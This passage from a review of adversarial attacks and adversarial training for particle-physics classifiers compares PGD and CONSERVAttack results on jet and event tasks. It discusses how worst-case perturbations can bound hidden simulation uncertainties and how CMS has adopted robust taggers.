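The attack changed 2–3% of predictions across three simulated tasks: separating top-quark pairs from W-boson pairs, separating quark jets from gluon jets, and deciding whether an event has more than 60 GeV of missing transverse energy, a sign of particles that escaped the detector. The table also shows the effect on simple cuts, fixed rules such as requiring more than two jets. The last two columns give the percentage of signal kept before and after the attack, with the network set to reject as much background as the cuts.

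| Task | Network's AUC | Signal kept by network | Signal kept by cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-quark or W-boson pairs | 0.842 → 0.815 | 60.0 → 58.0 | 39.4 → 39.4 |
| Quark or gluon jets | 0.704 → 0.692 | 79.4 → 78.1 | 57.1 → 56.3 |
| Missing energy | 0.668 → 0.658 | 49.0 → 48.0 | 40.5 → 40.1 |

On the first task, Flek and colleagues trained a second network to tell perturbed events from originals. Its AUC was 0.495, no better than guessing. A version of the attack based on Carlini and Wagner's loss gave similar results.

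The cuts lost no signal on the first task and very little on the other two, which Flek and colleagues attribute to the cuts' simplicity. But the attack followed the network's gradients, so its perturbations weren't designed for the cuts. An attack on the cuts themselves would push events just across their thresholds. Within the limits used here, a jet at 61 GeV could easily fall below a 60 GeV cut. That this attack doesn't transfer to the cuts is weaker evidence of robustness than a direct attack would give.

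The smallest network, on the first task, had the largest fall in AUC. Flek and colleagues suggest that it relied on a few important features, while the larger networks based their decisions on many particle tracks. The difference is smaller when the fall is measured as a share of each network's original AUC above the chance level of 0.5. The first network lost about 8% and the other two about 6%. The tasks and assumed uncertainties also differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the network.

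### Why the fooling ratios are so different

CONSERVAttack changed 89% of predictions on the Higgs task, while the later PGD attack changed 2–3% on its tasks. Most of the gap probably comes from what each attack has to preserve.

Suppose one event has a momentum of 20 GeV and another has 80 GeV. Swapping the two values changes both events greatly but leaves the histogram of momentum exactly the same. CONSERVAttack can make changes this large as long as other changes compensate for them in the histograms and correlations. With a 2% uncertainty and a limit of three standard deviations, the PGD attack can move the first momentum only to between 18.8 and 21.2 GeV. It can therefore flip only events that are already close to the classifier's decision boundary, and Flek and colleagues found that most of the flipped events were there.

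The two attacks also used different datasets and networks, and CONSERVAttack had 30 or 87 features to perturb, compared with 12 for PGD on the top-quark task. Running both on the same classifier would show how much of the gap comes from the limits alone, but nobody has done this yet.

The 2–3% from PGD applies to small errors in measuring individual particles. A flawed physics model, such as one of how quarks turn into jets, can cause errors larger than the detector's measurement error, so the PGD result can't rule out larger effects from such models. The 89% from CONSERVAttack covers simulations that reproduce the simple statistics but get the relations among many features badly wrong, though it also includes many changes that no plausible model would produce.

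### From worst cases to hidden uncertainty

Stein (2023), in *Improving robustness of jet tagging algorithms with adversarial training*, gives the main objection to all these attacks. Neither nature nor a simulation depends on which classifier the physicists will use, so there is no reason for an error to push every event in the direction that hurts that classifier most. In a model with many inputs, the effects of unrelated errors mostly cancel, as the effects of random noise do in images.

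The researchers behind these attacks agree, and propose using the results as a bound. Physicists can safely ignore a kind of error if even the worst permitted case barely changes a measurement. A large change is a reason to look more closely, though the true effect may still be small. Flek and colleagues suggest fixing the permitted errors in advance from what is known about the detector, then treating the loss of performance as an estimate of the hidden uncertainty. On the top-quark task, the share of signal kept fell from 60% to 58%, a relative change of 3.3%. If the known uncertainties came to 5%, the combined uncertainty would be √(5² + 3.3²), or about 6%.

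Bechtle and colleagues propose a similar rule based on the fooling ratio that remains after a detector network has removed suspicious events. Physicists need not add an uncertainty if this ratio is no larger than the known systematic uncertainties and the detector network flags similar shares of real and simulated events. Otherwise they should look for a flaw in the simulation and consider adding an uncertainty if they can't find one. But a fooling ratio isn't an error on a measured quantity. If 3% of events move from signal to background and the same number move the other way, the fooling ratio is positive but the total signal count doesn't change. The change in signal efficiency or in the final measurement would be more useful.

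A successful attack gives only what Nachman and Shimmin call "a lower bound for the upper bound", because a better attack might do more damage. The bound also covers only the kinds of error that the attack can introduce. Nachman and Shimmin's attack, for instance, could not add particles or split one into two, although both processes are hard to simulate.

There is some evidence that better classifiers depend more on details that simulations get wrong. *A High- and Variable-Dimensional Measurement of the Z+jets Differential Cross Section* (2026) reports that, in simulation, a newer network at the ATLAS experiment was about five times as good as its predecessor at rejecting jets from light quarks and gluons, but the gap between its performance in simulation and in real data was also larger. Although no attacker was involved, this fits Nachman and Shimmin's finding that a network became more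 fragile as it learned more from low-level features.

Physicists can measure and correct this gap where they have a suitable sample of real events. *Run 3 performance and advances in heavy-flavor jet tagging in CMS* (Sarkar, 2024) describes how CMS compares its classifiers on data and simulation, using samples rich in a known type of jet, and calculates scale factors to correct the simulation. If a classifier identifies 73% of bottom-quark jets in simulation but 60% in data, the scale factor is 0.82. Hidden uncertainty is therefore a bigger concern for signals without such a sample, like an undiscovered particle.

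Bechtle and colleagues also looked for adversarial behaviour in real collisions. They trained a detector on clean and attacked simulated events, then ran it on CMS data from 2012. It accepted real events about as often as clean simulated ones, so they concluded that adversarial-looking events alone probably can't explain why classifiers do worse on data. But the detector had learned to recognise only CONSERVAttack's perturbations, and a flaw in the simulation might look quite different.

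### Adversarial training and detectors in particle physics

Stein and colleagues were the first to use adversarial training for jet flavour tagging, the task of deciding whether a jet came from a bottom quark, a charm quark or something lighter. They trained one network on simulated jets and another on FGSM versions of the same jets. On clean jets, the two networks separated charm from light jets almost equally well, with AUCs of 0.759 and 0.757. On FGSM examples made for each network, performance fell by 21% for the ordinary network and 8.2% for the adversarially trained one.

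Because the training and the test both used FGSM, the 8.2% may not hold against an iterative attack. This is less serious here than in security, since a simulation doesn't search for the network's weaknesses. How well the network handles ordinary errors matters more. Stein reports that the adversarially trained network also did better when all the inputs shifted up or down, and when they contained random noise.

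*HHH Whitepaper* (2024) describes a comparison of two versions of DeepJet on collision events with a pair of muons from a likely Z boson. The adversarially trained version performed about as well as the other, and before any correction, its scores on real data agreed better with its scores on simulation. This is the most relevant evidence for the approach, because the distortions came from flaws in the simulation rather than from an attack.

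CMS has since adopted adversarial training. *Novel jet flavour tagging algorithms exploiting adversarial deep learning techniques* (2024), Stein's doctoral thesis, describes the first adversarially robust algorithm in the official reconstruction software of a particle detector. It uses a new attack called the Normed Gradient Method. Stein had earlier proposed replacing FGSM's sign step with the usual step for an L2 budget, which takes more account of how the features relate.

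CMS also trains its newer tagger, UParT, on distorted inputs. *Physics Objects in CMS Run 3* (2026) reports that the new taggers are in use, and *Machine learning in online and offline reconstruction and identification with CMS* (2026) calls UParT the experiment's best model for jets from heavy quarks. Adversarial training evidently didn't prevent this record performance, but UParT also has a new architecture, so its accuracy can't be credited to the training.

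Bechtle and colleagues tested two defences against CONSERVAttack on the Higgs task. For their "grey-box" attack, they computed most of the perturbations on other networks with the same architecture but different starting weights. These perturbations fooled an undefended network about 70% of the time. Repeated adversarial training reduced this rate to about 20% on average, or 15% if they picked the best version of the network in each run. A separate detector network reduced it to 5–8% by removing events that looked adversarial.

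None of these attacks took the defence into account, and Bechtle and colleagues acknowledge that resisting a white-box attack is much harder. They argue that the weaker test is more realistic because a simulation has no access to the classifier's weights. That is reasonable for estimating likely errors, but a transferred attack can't establish the worst case that their workflow is supposed to bound. The detector also discarded roughly a fifth of clean events on the jet task at its strictest settings.

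The detector's success also shows that CONSERVAttack changes the data in ways that the marginal distributions and correlations don't capture. Physicists could train similar detectors to compare simulation with data directly, which would test many more relations than a correlation matrix does. The PGD perturbations would be harder to find this way, because a detector did no better than guessing on them.

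Retraining on a mixture of original and perturbed events largely removed the effect of the PGD attack. On the top-quark task, the retrained network's AUC was 0.840 on original events and 0.846 on perturbed ones. However, Flek and colleagues made those perturbations before retraining and describe no new attack on the retrained network. The slightly higher score on perturbed events could be due to chance, or to mild label leaking, since the attack uses the true label.

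Making a network less sensitive to one known error can also make physicists too confident. *A Cautionary Tale of Decorrelating Theory Uncertainties* (2021) examined classifiers trained to give the same results on two different simulations. Physicists often estimate theoretical uncertainty from the difference between two simulations, so this training made the estimate small. A third simulation, not used in training, showed that the true uncertainty was much larger. Adversarial training could cause the same problem if physicists measured the remaining uncertainty with the attack they had trained against.
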